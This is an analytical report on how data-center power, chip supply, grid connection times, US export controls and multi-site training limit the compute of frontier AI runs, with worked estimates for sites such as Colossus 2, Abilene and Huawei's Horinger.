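Dividing the 10 GW example by 10,000 gives the figures for a single megawatt of facility power. One megawatt runs about five racks, or 370 GPUs, with a combined peak of 1.8×10^18 FLOP/s. In 100 days at 30% utilization they perform about 5×10^24 FLOP. (The unrounded result is 4.8×10^24, but none of the inputs is precise enough for the difference to matter.)

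The 370 GPUs match the previous section's figure, because the small differences in the assumed overheads cancel out.

For other durations and utilizations, the conversion scales in proportion:

C ≈ 5×10^24 × facility MW × (days ÷ 100) × (utilization ÷ 30%)

The reverse calculation gives the power needed for a run of a known size. In the table, power is facility power in megawatts, and the second column gives the number of GB200 GPUs needed for a 100-day run at 30% utilization.

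| Training compute (FLOP) | GPUs | 100 days, 30% | 30 days, 30% | 300 days, 30% | 100 days, 20% | 100 days, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 75 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 10^25 | 750 | 2 | 7 | 0.7 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 10^26 | 7,500 | 20 | 67 | 7 | 30 | 12 |
| 10^27 | 75,000 | 200 | 670 | 67 | 300 | 120 |
| 10^28 | 750,000 | 2,000 | 6,700 | 670 | 3,000 | 1,200 |

A single rack can complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over 100 days. Completing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 20 MW, well below the 100 MW threshold under which Epoch AI finds data centers hardest to detect. A 100 MW site could perform 5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, as much as Grok 4's training took.

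Duration makes the largest difference. Extending a run from 30 days to 300 cuts the power needed by a factor of ten, while raising utilization from 20% to 50% cuts it by a factor of 2.5. At the extremes, a 10^27 FLOP run could need 1,000 MW (30 days at 20% utilization) or 40 MW (300 days at 50%). Both cases are unlikely, but the gap between them shows that power alone is a poor guide to a run's compute when its duration is unknown.

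The reference conversion holds only for GB200 servers and 8-bit training. H100s do less calculation per watt, so one megawatt gives about 3×10^24 FLOP in 100 days of 8-bit training, and half that in 16-bit. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 MW of facility power. For that much power over 72 days, the reference conversion would give 9.7×10^25 FLOP, about 2.4 times the actual 4×10^25. Three factors account for the difference: the H100s were about 1.6 times less efficient, the 16-bit format halved their speed, and the run's 40% utilization was a third higher than the assumed 30%.

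Starting from H100-equivalents is easier for a site with a mixture of chips. Each H100-equivalent performs about 5×10^21 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization, so Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million of them, could perform about 5.7×10^27 FLOP in that time. The reference conversion gives 5.7×10^27 to 6.6×10^27 FLOP for the site's 946 MW of IT power, at a PUE between 1.2 and 1.4. Either way, the site could train a model with more than five times the compute of GPT-6 Astra.

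### How companies divide their chips

Nobody is known to have done a run of that size yet, mainly because companies need their chips for more than pretraining and reinforcement learning. They also use them for experiments, for generating artificial training text, and for running finished models for users (inference). In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the power used for AI was split about equally among training, experiments and inference.

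That is an industry-wide average, and individual companies differ. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D (training and experiments). R&D had a higher share in 2024.

Anthropic spends relatively less on inference. Its IPO filing reports compute costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the filing that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A year earlier, serving customers took up to 44%. The 66% overstates the share available for training, because Anthropic's engineers now use Claude for most of their coding and the filing doesn't separate that use from research. Anthropic also warns that customer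 demand exceeds the compute it has, so the share for serving might be larger if it had more chips.

Most of the R&D compute goes to experiments and to models that companies never release. Denain and Wu estimated how much goes to final training runs, which produce the released models. They took the R&D compute spending of MiniMax and Z.ai from the companies' stock market listing documents. They then estimated the FLOP used to train each company's released models and converted it into dollars, using an assumed utilization and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.

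| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI spent a further $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so final training runs accounted for only about 7% of its total compute spending.

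These shares are rough. If utilization was higher than Denain and Wu assumed, the final runs cost less and their share of spending was even smaller. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on the cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which they could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP was probably somewhat higher than their share of spending.

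A training run can occupy a large share of a company's chips while it lasts, yet use only a few percent of the company's compute for the year. A run that occupies a quarter of the chips for 100 days uses only 7% of the year's compute. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 GPUs, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents, were at most 14% of OpenAI's capacity, which Epoch AI estimates at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

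The same run would have been far harder for OpenAI a year earlier, when it had around 500,000 GPUs. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs. It would have occupied about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible" because the company needed them for its users and experiments. OpenAI did the run once it had more than three times as many GPUs, and there is little reason to think it had to stop much else.

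Companies also choose to use compute for things other than a bigger pretraining run. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's run for GPT-5 was smaller than its run for GPT-4.5 because the company was focusing on the later stages of training. According to SemiAnalysis, for 18 months OpenAI built its main models, including o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, by applying more reinforcement learning to a single pretrained model, GPT-4o. Meanwhile its data centers kept growing, so each final run needed a smaller share of them.

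Anthropic is the clearest case of a company training well below its limit. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for 6×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Most of those models therefore took less than 2% of what the company's chips could have performed in 100 days. McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

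### What this means for a single site

Multiplying a site's power by 5×10^24 FLOP gives a ceiling, and the run that the site will actually host is usually smaller. For a site with 1 GW of facility power and GB200 servers, the results for different shares are:

| Share of the chips in one run | Where the share comes from | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | The whole site | 5×10^27 |
| 80% | Epoch AI's assumption for a company that puts training first | 4×10^27 |
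| 33% | An even split between training, experiments and inference | 1.7×10^27 |
| 14% | GPT-6 Astra's largest possible share of OpenAI's chips | 7×10^26 |

All but the first row are shares of a company's total capacity, and a company with several sites can divide each one differently. It can serve its users from one site and fill another with a single training run. Astra, for example, took up at least half of Abilene. The lower rows are therefore most useful for a company with one large site, or for estimating how a company will use all its sites together.

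A company can also change the split quickly. It can postpone experiments or limit free users for three months without any outwardly visible change to the building or its power supply. One of the middle rows is probably the best guess for forecasting the next model, but a regulator who needs to know what a site could train if its owner wanted to can safely use only the first row.

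## Finding out whether power or chips set the limit

A ceiling calculated from a site's power assumes that the owner has enough chips to use all of it. This can be checked by comparing how many chips the power could run with how many the owner could have by the same date, including orders and rentals. The smaller number sets the limit.

The number of GPUs a site can power and the number it has can be very close. Based on the generators at Colossus 2 in June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that SpaceXAI had power for about 900 MW of computing equipment, enough for about 430,000 GPUs in GB200 servers. The company's stock market filing described clusters that add up to at least 440,000 GPUs. A close match is expected if a company switches chips on as soon as it can power them, but it doesn't show whether power or chip supply limits the site. Epoch AI's power estimates can easily be off by a factor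 of 1.4, so the site could have had enough power for anywhere from about 310,000 to 600,000 GPUs.

Cooling can also set the limit. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have power for about 1.5 GW of IT equipment by early 2027 but permanent cooling for only about 1.4 GW, so SpaceXAI would need mobile coolers to use the rest.

### Signs of each case

When the estimates are close, the owner's behavior is better evidence. A company short of power has chips it can't use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*). Such a company will pay a lot to get electricity quickly, for example by bringing in turbines on trucks. It also limits the power of each chip so that it can run more of them, and replaces old chips with more efficient ones.

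A company short of chips has live power and empty racks. Because it has megawatts to spare, it keeps inefficient chips running and is in no hurry to install generators. It also rents chips elsewhere.

An empty data center could lack either power or chips. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) notes that some developers finish a data center and then can't connect it to the grid. In a satellite photo, that site looks much like one with power and no chips. The two sites differ in whether the substation is live and whether the owner has chips waiting.

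### Colossus 2 and its turbines

SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had about 110,000 GPUs running there by October. It powered them with gas turbines placed just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI.

The site now has 89 turbines with a total capacity of about 2.5 GW, Tom's Hardware reports from an analysis by SemiAnalysis. SpaceXAI won't be able to keep using them all. Emissions rules will eventually hold it to about 1.24 GW, and it has promised to phase out the extra turbines, which Mississippi lets it run temporarily, by July 2027. A planned grid connection would add about 1.2 GW. At 2.7 kW of facility power per GPU, these supplies could run:

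| Power supply | GW | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| All 89 turbines, until July 2027 | 2.5 | 930,000 |
| Permitted turbines alone | 1.24 | 460,000 |
| Permitted turbines and grid connection | 2.44 | 900,000 |

Even with the grid connection, the site would be 300 MW short, which implies a peak load of about 2.7 GW. SemiAnalysis expects 1,377 Tesla Megapack batteries to cover the gap, helped by swings in the computing load and possibly by outside power. A Megapack stores roughly 4 MWh, so the batteries could supply 300 MW for about 18 hours. They have to recharge, so this works only if the load regularly falls below 2.44 GW. It probably would, since average draw at three quarters of peak would be about 2 GW.

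A bigger risk is that the extra turbines stop before the grid connection is ready. Elon Musk said on September 25, 2026, that 550,000 GPUs were already working at the site, which would need about 1.5 GW of facility power. If the turbines stopped too early, SpaceXAI would have to switch off around 90,000 GPUs or run all of them at reduced power.

Musk's figure of 550,000 GPUs doesn't fit the 946 MW of IT power that Epoch AI lists for the site. That would leave 1.7 kW per GPU, less than a GB200 or GB300 server alone is rated to draw per GPU. At the usual rate of about 2.1 kW, 550,000 GPUs need nearly 1.2 GW. The most likely explanation is that the 946 MW figure is out of date, since it is based on evidence from June and SpaceXAI has expanded the site in steps of 110,000 or 220,000 GPUs. One more step of 110,000 would bring the June total to exactly 550,000. Epoch AI also gives a figure of 1,246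 MW, which is probably newer and would be enough for about 580,000 GPUs. But SpaceXAI could also have capped the chips' power. At the 1.4 kW per GPU of the capped 83,000-GPU cluster, plus other IT equipment, 946 MW would also run about 580,000 GPUs.

Musk also says he is "highly confident" that the company can build 10 GW of data centers in 2027. If that is facility power, it would be enough to run 3.7 million GPUs in GB200-type servers or about 2.2 million of the newer Rubin GPUs. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million AI chips to all its customers in 2026, so a company with that much power might well run short of chips.

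### Why a grid connection takes years

Before a large user can connect, the grid operator has to study how the new load will change power flows and whether the grid needs upgrades. Operators usually take requests in the order they arrive, so valuable projects wait behind less important ones. If the local lines and substations are full, somebody has to build more, which takes longer than building the data center, according to *From Grid to Chip*.

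The often-quoted 55-month wait for a grid connection is the median for power plants in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. That figure doesn't cover data centers, whose wait seems to be at least as long in the worst places. CSIS's *Large Load Reform* reports that developers in some US regions wait as long as seven years to bring large loads (above 20 MW) online. In Europe, the average wait for data centers above 100 MW is 6.1 years, according to a survey covered in TechRadar's *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected*. A supplier of power equipment, which profits when customers give up on the grid, ran that survey.

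The US federal energy regulator has ordered six grid operators to show that their rules meet its criteria for speed and consumer protection, which is less than developers had hoped for. *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) describes rules that are more fragmented than ever.

### What a delay costs

It can make sense to pay far more for power to avoid the queue because the chips are so valuable. In a 2026 study of power for AI data centers, Newkirk and colleagues value each GPU-hour lost to waiting at $2.40, the rental price of an H100. At that rate, a year's delay for 100,000 GPUs costs $2.1 billion. The same GPUs would use around 0.9 TWh of electricity a year, which would cost about $240 million even at 27 cents per kWh, the modeled cost of off-grid solar power with batteries in West Texas. A year of waiting therefore costs as much as nearly nine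 years of electricity at that price.

The study assumes that solar panels and batteries take two years to build, a gas plant about four, and a grid connection between two and a half and five, depending on the state. If delay is ignored, the grid is generally cheapest. When delay is included, solar with batteries is cheapest in 85% of US locations. If developers could build gas plants in three years, solar would be cheapest in about 55% of locations and gas in 35%.

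Two of Newkirk and colleagues' assumptions are open to question. They use waiting times for power plants as a stand-in for those of data centers. They also count the full rental price as lost, which is right for GPUs sitting in a warehouse but too high for a company that can delay buying them. The conclusion still has some room for error, because in the median location solar beats the grid as long as a GPU-hour is worth more than $1.61.

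Buyers of new gas turbines wait four to seven years, so few companies can copy Colossus 2. Some of SpaceXAI's turbines are mounted on truck beds, and SemiAnalysis attributes much of the company's speed to its access to Tesla's manufacturing.

### Connecting sooner by agreeing to cut back

Power companies build enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand is highest. A data center that cuts its use in those hours could, in principle, connect without new power plants. In September 2026, Google, Nvidia and the startup Emerald AI launched the AI Energy Management Alliance to promote this arrangement. Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, presents it as a way to get larger connections faster.

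A data center could connect to the grid years sooner if planners choose the site and the data center accepts limits on its power use. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (2026) compares 12 to 18 months for this kind of connection with five to eight years for one that needs major grid works.

Emerald AI's chief executive, Varun Sivaram, says flexible data centers could draw 100 GW from the existing US grid, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA and Google's new coalition*. That would be enough for 37 million GB200 GPUs, more than six times the number of chips Nvidia will ship this year, so power would no longer be the limit.

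Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, think the realistic figure is about half that. They modeled the US power system hour by hour in 16 regions, adding 10 to 150 GW of load but no new power plants. With 50 GW, the new users had to give up less than 0.1% of their electricity over the year, but in 14 of the 16 regions they had to cut more than 90% of their load in at least one hour. The deepest cut that Johnson and colleagues cite from a working AI data center was 25% for three hours. With 100 GW, the cuts added up to 146 hours a year on average.

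A site that has to go almost to zero must either stop work or have its own generators for its entire load, which would require the same scarce turbines. Stopping may be easier for training than for most uses, and much easier than for a data center that serves users all day, because a developer can save a run and resume it later. In the 50 GW case, no region needed cuts for more than 20 hours a year or eight hours at a time. Twenty hours is less than 1% of a 100-day run. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, losing that time on 100,000 GPUs would cost about $5 million, far less than the cost of waiting a year in the queue.

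The 50 GW result assumes that developers build where the grid has the most room, but they mostly don't. Virginia and its neighbors are due to get about 13 GW of new data center load by 2030, while the model allocates less than 4 GW there. If data centers are built at the announced locations and no new power plants are added, those in that region would face power cuts in more than 550 hours a year.

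### Horinger, a site short of good chips

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is the opposite case. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 MW of IT power and that its chips, Huawei's own Ascend 910B and 910C, provide as much computing capacity as 81,000 H100s. The site has 18% of the 946 MW listed for Colossus 2 but only 7% of its compute.

| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Per MW |
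|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 810 |
| Horinger | Ascend 910B, 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Horinger, projected for 2028 | also Ascend 950 | 351 | 141,000 | 400 |

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives the figures for the older Memphis site. GB200 servers provide about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so Horinger's 170 MW would support about 200,000 if it used them. Applying the reference conversion to the site would give about 1.1×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, but its actual chips could do about 4×10^26 at the same 30% utilization, and probably less in practice. According to tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, a 910C reaches about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with 76% on paper in 16-bit arithmetic.

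Huawei's chips may get worse before they get better. Epoch AI assumes that Horinger's next building will use the Ascend 950, which has about half the peak speed of an H100. That works out to only about 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The 950 uses smaller pieces of silicon than the 910C, probably because Chinese factories make too many defective large ones.

Epoch AI also assumes that only 76% of Horinger's rack space is in use, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. Empty racks could have other causes, so this is weak evidence of a chip shortage. Huawei's total production is much better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. At Horinger's efficiency, these chips would need only about 1.8 GW of IT power, less than Microsoft plans for one site in Wisconsin. Nvidia's output for the year, about 23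 million H100-equivalents, would need up to 20 GW. This difference helps explain why Nvidia's customers run short of power while Huawei's run short of chips.

### Z.ai's gigawatt

In July 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) covered a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a 1 GW data center containing only Chinese chips. A gigawatt would support 0.9 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents with GB200 servers, depending on whether it refers to facility or IT power, but only 370,000 to 480,000 with chips as efficient as Horinger's.

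Even that is probably far above what the site has now. Z.ai has switched on only part of it, and filling it would take about half the compute Huawei will produce this year for all its customers. Z.ai may buy from other Chinese chipmakers too, but Huawei is the largest.

The reported clusters are also small, at 10,000 chips each. If they are 910Cs, one cluster needs about 16 MW of IT power. In 100 days of 16-bit training at 30% utilization, it could perform about 2×10^25 FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took in 2023. A bigger run would need several connected clusters. Chinese companies can build larger clusters. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reports that Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. But an outsider can infer very little about what Z.ai can train from the gigawatt alone.

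### How export controls limit the chips

US export controls limit how many chips Chinese companies can get and how good the chips they make can be, but don't restrict China's electricity supply. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, explains how they work. Since October 2022, the United States has banned exports to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 from 2020. Foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC may not make advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. The United States and its allies also restrict China's access to the machines it would need to make better chips itself. Since December 2024, the United States has also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory beside an accelerator's processor.

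Chinese companies have obtained chips despite these controls. TSMC made nearly three million pieces of AI silicon for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the rules, and smugglers have brought in tens of thousands of Nvidia's best GPUs. In December 2025, the Trump administration also announced that it would allow China to buy the H200, an H100 with faster memory. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own chipmakers could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029.

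Chinese companies could also legally rent American chips in data centers abroad, which let them use another country's power as well. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases would double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

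### How long China's shortage will last

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "very, very close" behind. A Huawei executive went further that year and claimed that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Both have an interest in that view, since Nvidia wants permission to sell in China and Huawei wants customers to trust its chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) agreed that Chinese chips had improved quickly on paper, but expected low production and unreliable software to keep China at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade.

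SemiAnalysis makes the more serious case that the shortage will be brief. It estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But a die is a bare piece of silicon that needs memory to become a working accelerator. For 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million dies but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. So the disagreement is largely about how fast China can make that memory.

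Epoch AI expects this to take years. Half of the chips it counts for Huawei in 2026 use slower memory, and it expects most of the rest to use foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile will run out this year. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's own supply of that memory in 2028 would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

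Epoch AI expects that by then Huawei's memory supply will be improving and the speed of each chip will have become the main problem. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for its older factories, but the first Ascend chip built that way isn't due until 2030. Nvidia plans to use a similar technique in 2028, with smaller transistors.

The forecast through 2028 looks fairly solid where it depends on factories that already exist or are under construction. It would fail if the United States allowed large sales of Nvidia chips to China, or if China produced memory much faster than expected. Forecasts beyond 2030 are far less certain. If China eventually makes enough good chips, its ample electricity will start to matter, and American developers may still be waiting for grid connections.

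## Combining the power of several sites for one run

A developer that can't get enough electricity at one campus can train a single model at several campuses at once. The power available at each campus then limits only that campus's share of the work. The size of the run depends on how many campuses the developer has and how well it can connect them.

### How sites share the work

Developers already spread every large run over thousands of chips and divide the work in several ways at once. In tensor parallelism, a group of chips splits each multiplication and has to exchange results constantly. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the group with the next layers. In data parallelism, each group has a copy of the whole model and processes different text.

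Data parallelism suits distant sites because they need to exchange results only once per batch, the amount of text a cluster processes before it adjusts the model's parameters. Each site processes a share of the batch in proportion to its computing speed and calculates a gradient, a list of how much to raise or lower each parameter. The sites then combine their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so their copies of the model stay identical. The model learns the same as it would if one data center had processed the whole batch.

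Only pretraining needs such close coordination. In reinforcement learning, each site can generate attempts at tasks on its own if it periodically receives updated parameters. As developers shift compute to reinforcement learning, a larger share of each run becomes easy to spread across sites.

### Epoch AI's design for 23 sites

In Epoch AI's plan for the 10 GW cluster that could perform 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, 23 sites would pretrain one model together. Each site would be near a gas power plant in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, generates only 2% of what it could in a year because it runs only when demand peaks. Together, the 23 plants have almost exactly 10 GW to spare. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would be available, but takes them as a sign that companies could find that much power in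 the region.

A 4,800 km ring of optical fiber would connect the sites. Each site would send pieces of its gradient around the ring, and the others would add their own values until every site had the total. The data crossing each link would be about the size of the whole model.

The sites may have to wait during this exchange, so it must be short compared with the time they spend calculating. That time depends on the batch size. A bigger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond a certain point, the critical batch size, more text barely improves it. Bergsma and colleagues (2025) proposed that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training text. Epoch AI extrapolated their results to 2,000 trillion tokens and got 1.1 billion tokens per batch. The timing follows:

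2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million batches

100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds per batch

Epoch AI allows the exchange 5% of that time, or about 250 milliseconds (ms). Even if the sites did nothing else during each exchange, the run would take only five days longer. The exchange time has two parts, the time to transmit the data and the time the signal needs to travel around the ring:

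exchange time = parameters × 16 bits ÷ bandwidth + ring length × 5 microseconds per km

Epoch AI's hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for any one token. Its gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 10^15 bits). Sending the gradient over links of 6 petabits per second (Pbps) takes 190 ms, and light takes another 24 ms to travel 4,800 km through fiber. The total is about 215 ms, just inside the limit.

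A link of 6 Pbps has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. The servers could handle it, since even the smallest site would have 1,530 racks with a combined network speed of 44 Pbps. Epoch AI estimates that the link would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for the switches. That is a small fraction of the project's cost, since the buildings would cost about $90 billion and the GPU racks another $150 billion.

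Epoch AI's breakdown doesn't list the optical transceivers that put the data onto the fiber. The ring would need about 345,000 of them at 800 gigabits per second (Gbps) each, so every $3,000 in unit price would add roughly $1 billion. But even a network ten times as expensive as Epoch AI's estimate would add less than 2% to the cost of the buildings and racks.

### The assumption that could break the design

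The design depends most on the critical batch size, because smaller batches mean more exchanges. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a study of training at Meta, puts the critical batch size of recent large models at tens of millions of tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, was trained with batches of up to 63 million tokens. These figures don't directly contradict Epoch AI's, because those models trained on far less text than 2,000 trillion tokens. But the same square-root rule would give about 135 million tokens for a run with 30 trillion tokens, which is more than Li and colleagues describe, so Epoch AI's extrapolation may be too high.

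If the cluster could use only 63 million tokens per batch, each batch would take 0.27 seconds, and limiting the exchange to 5% of that would allow 14 ms. No amount of bandwidth would be enough, because the signal's travel time alone is 24 ms. Hollow fiber, which carries light about 1.5 times as fast, would still take 16 ms. With Epoch AI's 6 Pbps links, the run would take about 180 days instead of 100 if the cluster did not calculate and exchange data at the same time.

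The real delay would be shorter because a site finishes the gradient for the model's last layer first and can send it while it computes the gradients for earlier layers. Meta already does this between its buildings. So a much smaller critical batch size would probably slow the run but not make it impossible.

The other assumptions matter less. Doubling the number of parameters would roughly double the bandwidth the links need, which a company could buy. The sites exchange gradients for every parameter, including those that are inactive for most tokens, so a model with 4 trillion parameters that were all active would need only about 330 terabits per second (Tbps), an eighteenth as much.

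### What companies have done

Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, at several sites. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told the trade publication DCD that there were "multiple clusters within those sites" but wouldn't say how many sites there were. According to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*, each group of 4,096 Google chips held one copy of the model, and Google used data parallelism between the groups. Lockwood also notes that OpenAI confirmed using more than one cluster for GPT-4.5.

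Meta is more open about its methods. It trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, up from 16,000 in a single building for Llama 3. Li and colleagues report that only 11% of the data traffic passes between buildings, and that the GPUs stay busy. But these buildings are relatively close together, so the run is weak evidence of how well training would work across sites a thousand kilometers apart.

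Nvidia tested that distance in 2025 by training a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, first in one Chicago data center and then split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. The two sites together reached over 96% of the single site's speed, and utilization fell from 51% to 49%. Nvidia sells the equipment and software for this kind of training, and the 10 GW design has about 1,200 times as many GPUs as the test used. Still, the test shows that that distance alone doesn't prevent two sites from training one model in step.

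In the same test, a signal took 21 ms to travel to the other site, roughly 1,000 km away, and back. That is about twice what Epoch AI's figure of 5 microseconds per kilometer predicts. Cables rarely run straight between two cities, and the equipment along the way adds some delay. If the 4,800 km ring also had twice the predicted latency, an exchange would take about 240 ms, which would still only just fit.

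Microsoft has built the largest publicly described network for combining several sites in one training run. Its Fairwater data center near Atlanta began operating in October 2025, and the company finished the first one in Wisconsin in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). The sites are roughly 700 miles apart, GeekWire reports, and each is meant to hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs. ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине* says they are now connected.

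Microsoft built so far from its first site because land and power made it necessary to spread the work, according to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Its network has 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, about 40 times the length of Epoch AI's ring. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, put Microsoft's fiber contracts at more than $10 billion, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. That is about 25 times Epoch AI's $410 million estimate for the ring, which makes the estimate plausible.

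The links are slower than those in the 23-site design. Lockwood quotes a Microsoft executive who put the network's capacity in 2025 at up to 400 Tbps. At that speed, exchanging a gradient for 72 trillion parameters would take almost three seconds, and one for 5 trillion would take 0.2 seconds. So the network is probably fast enough for today's models but too slow for the one Epoch AI imagined unless the sites exchange less data. In its announcements, Microsoft doesn't name any model trained across the two sites.

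OpenAI trained its largest models of 2026 at a single campus in Abilene. GPT-5.5 was trained there, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). So was GPT-6 Astra. An OpenAI vice president called its training the company's first pretraining run there on more than 100,000 GPUs, as reported in 第一财经's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026). Jensen Huang expects the next model to use 400,000 GPUs, which might fill the whole Abilene complex, according to Infobae.

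Google may be the first to go further. Google Cloud says its new Virgo network connects 134,000 of its latest chips at up to 47 Pbps and can extend across data centers. Converge Digest reports Google's claim that it can train on more than a million chips, but the claim is about capability, not a completed run.

| Run | Chips | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, Google | undisclosed | several sites, distances undisclosed |
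| Llama 4, Meta | over 100,000 GPUs | several buildings, relatively close together |
| Nvidia's test | 3,072 GPUs | two sites, 1,000 km apart |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | about 100,000 GPUs | one campus |

The table has no run that is both large and known to span a long distance.

### Exchanging results less often

Sites can also train separately for many steps before combining their results. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), from Google DeepMind. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own text, updating the parameters after every batch without exchanging data with the other sites. After a set number of steps, the sites average the changes in their copies since the last shared version and use the result to make a new shared version. If they do this every 24 steps, they send about a twenty-fourth as much data as they would if they combined results after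 every step.

Taking more training steps between exchanges makes the model worse, according to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026). The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the average of their changes moves further from the adjustment that closely coordinated sites would have made.

Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google used the latest version of its method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions. The connections ran at only 2–5 Gbps, and training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary data parallelism. Models trained with the method scored almost as well on standard tests as those trained with ordinary data parallelism, 64.1% compared with 64.4%.

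*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step while the sites keep calculating. A central coordinator combines the fragments and doesn't wait for sites that are offline or far behind. In a test with eight groups of chips, some slower than others, the model scored 54.4 on text tasks when the coordinator waited for every group, but the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. When the coordinator took whatever arrived first, the chips stayed busy, but the text score fell to 51.4 and the score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short waiting period restored nearly all the lost quality and kept the chips busy.

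Google compared quality in models with up to 9 billion parameters. One of the main comparisons used a model with 5 billion parameters. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 3×10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/30,000 as much as GPT-6 Astra. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, which is a reason to expect it to work at larger scale. But a gap of half a percentage point in a small test could hide a problem that matters in a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta considers only methods that leave the result of training unchanged, because others would make it harder for its researchers to improve and debug their models.

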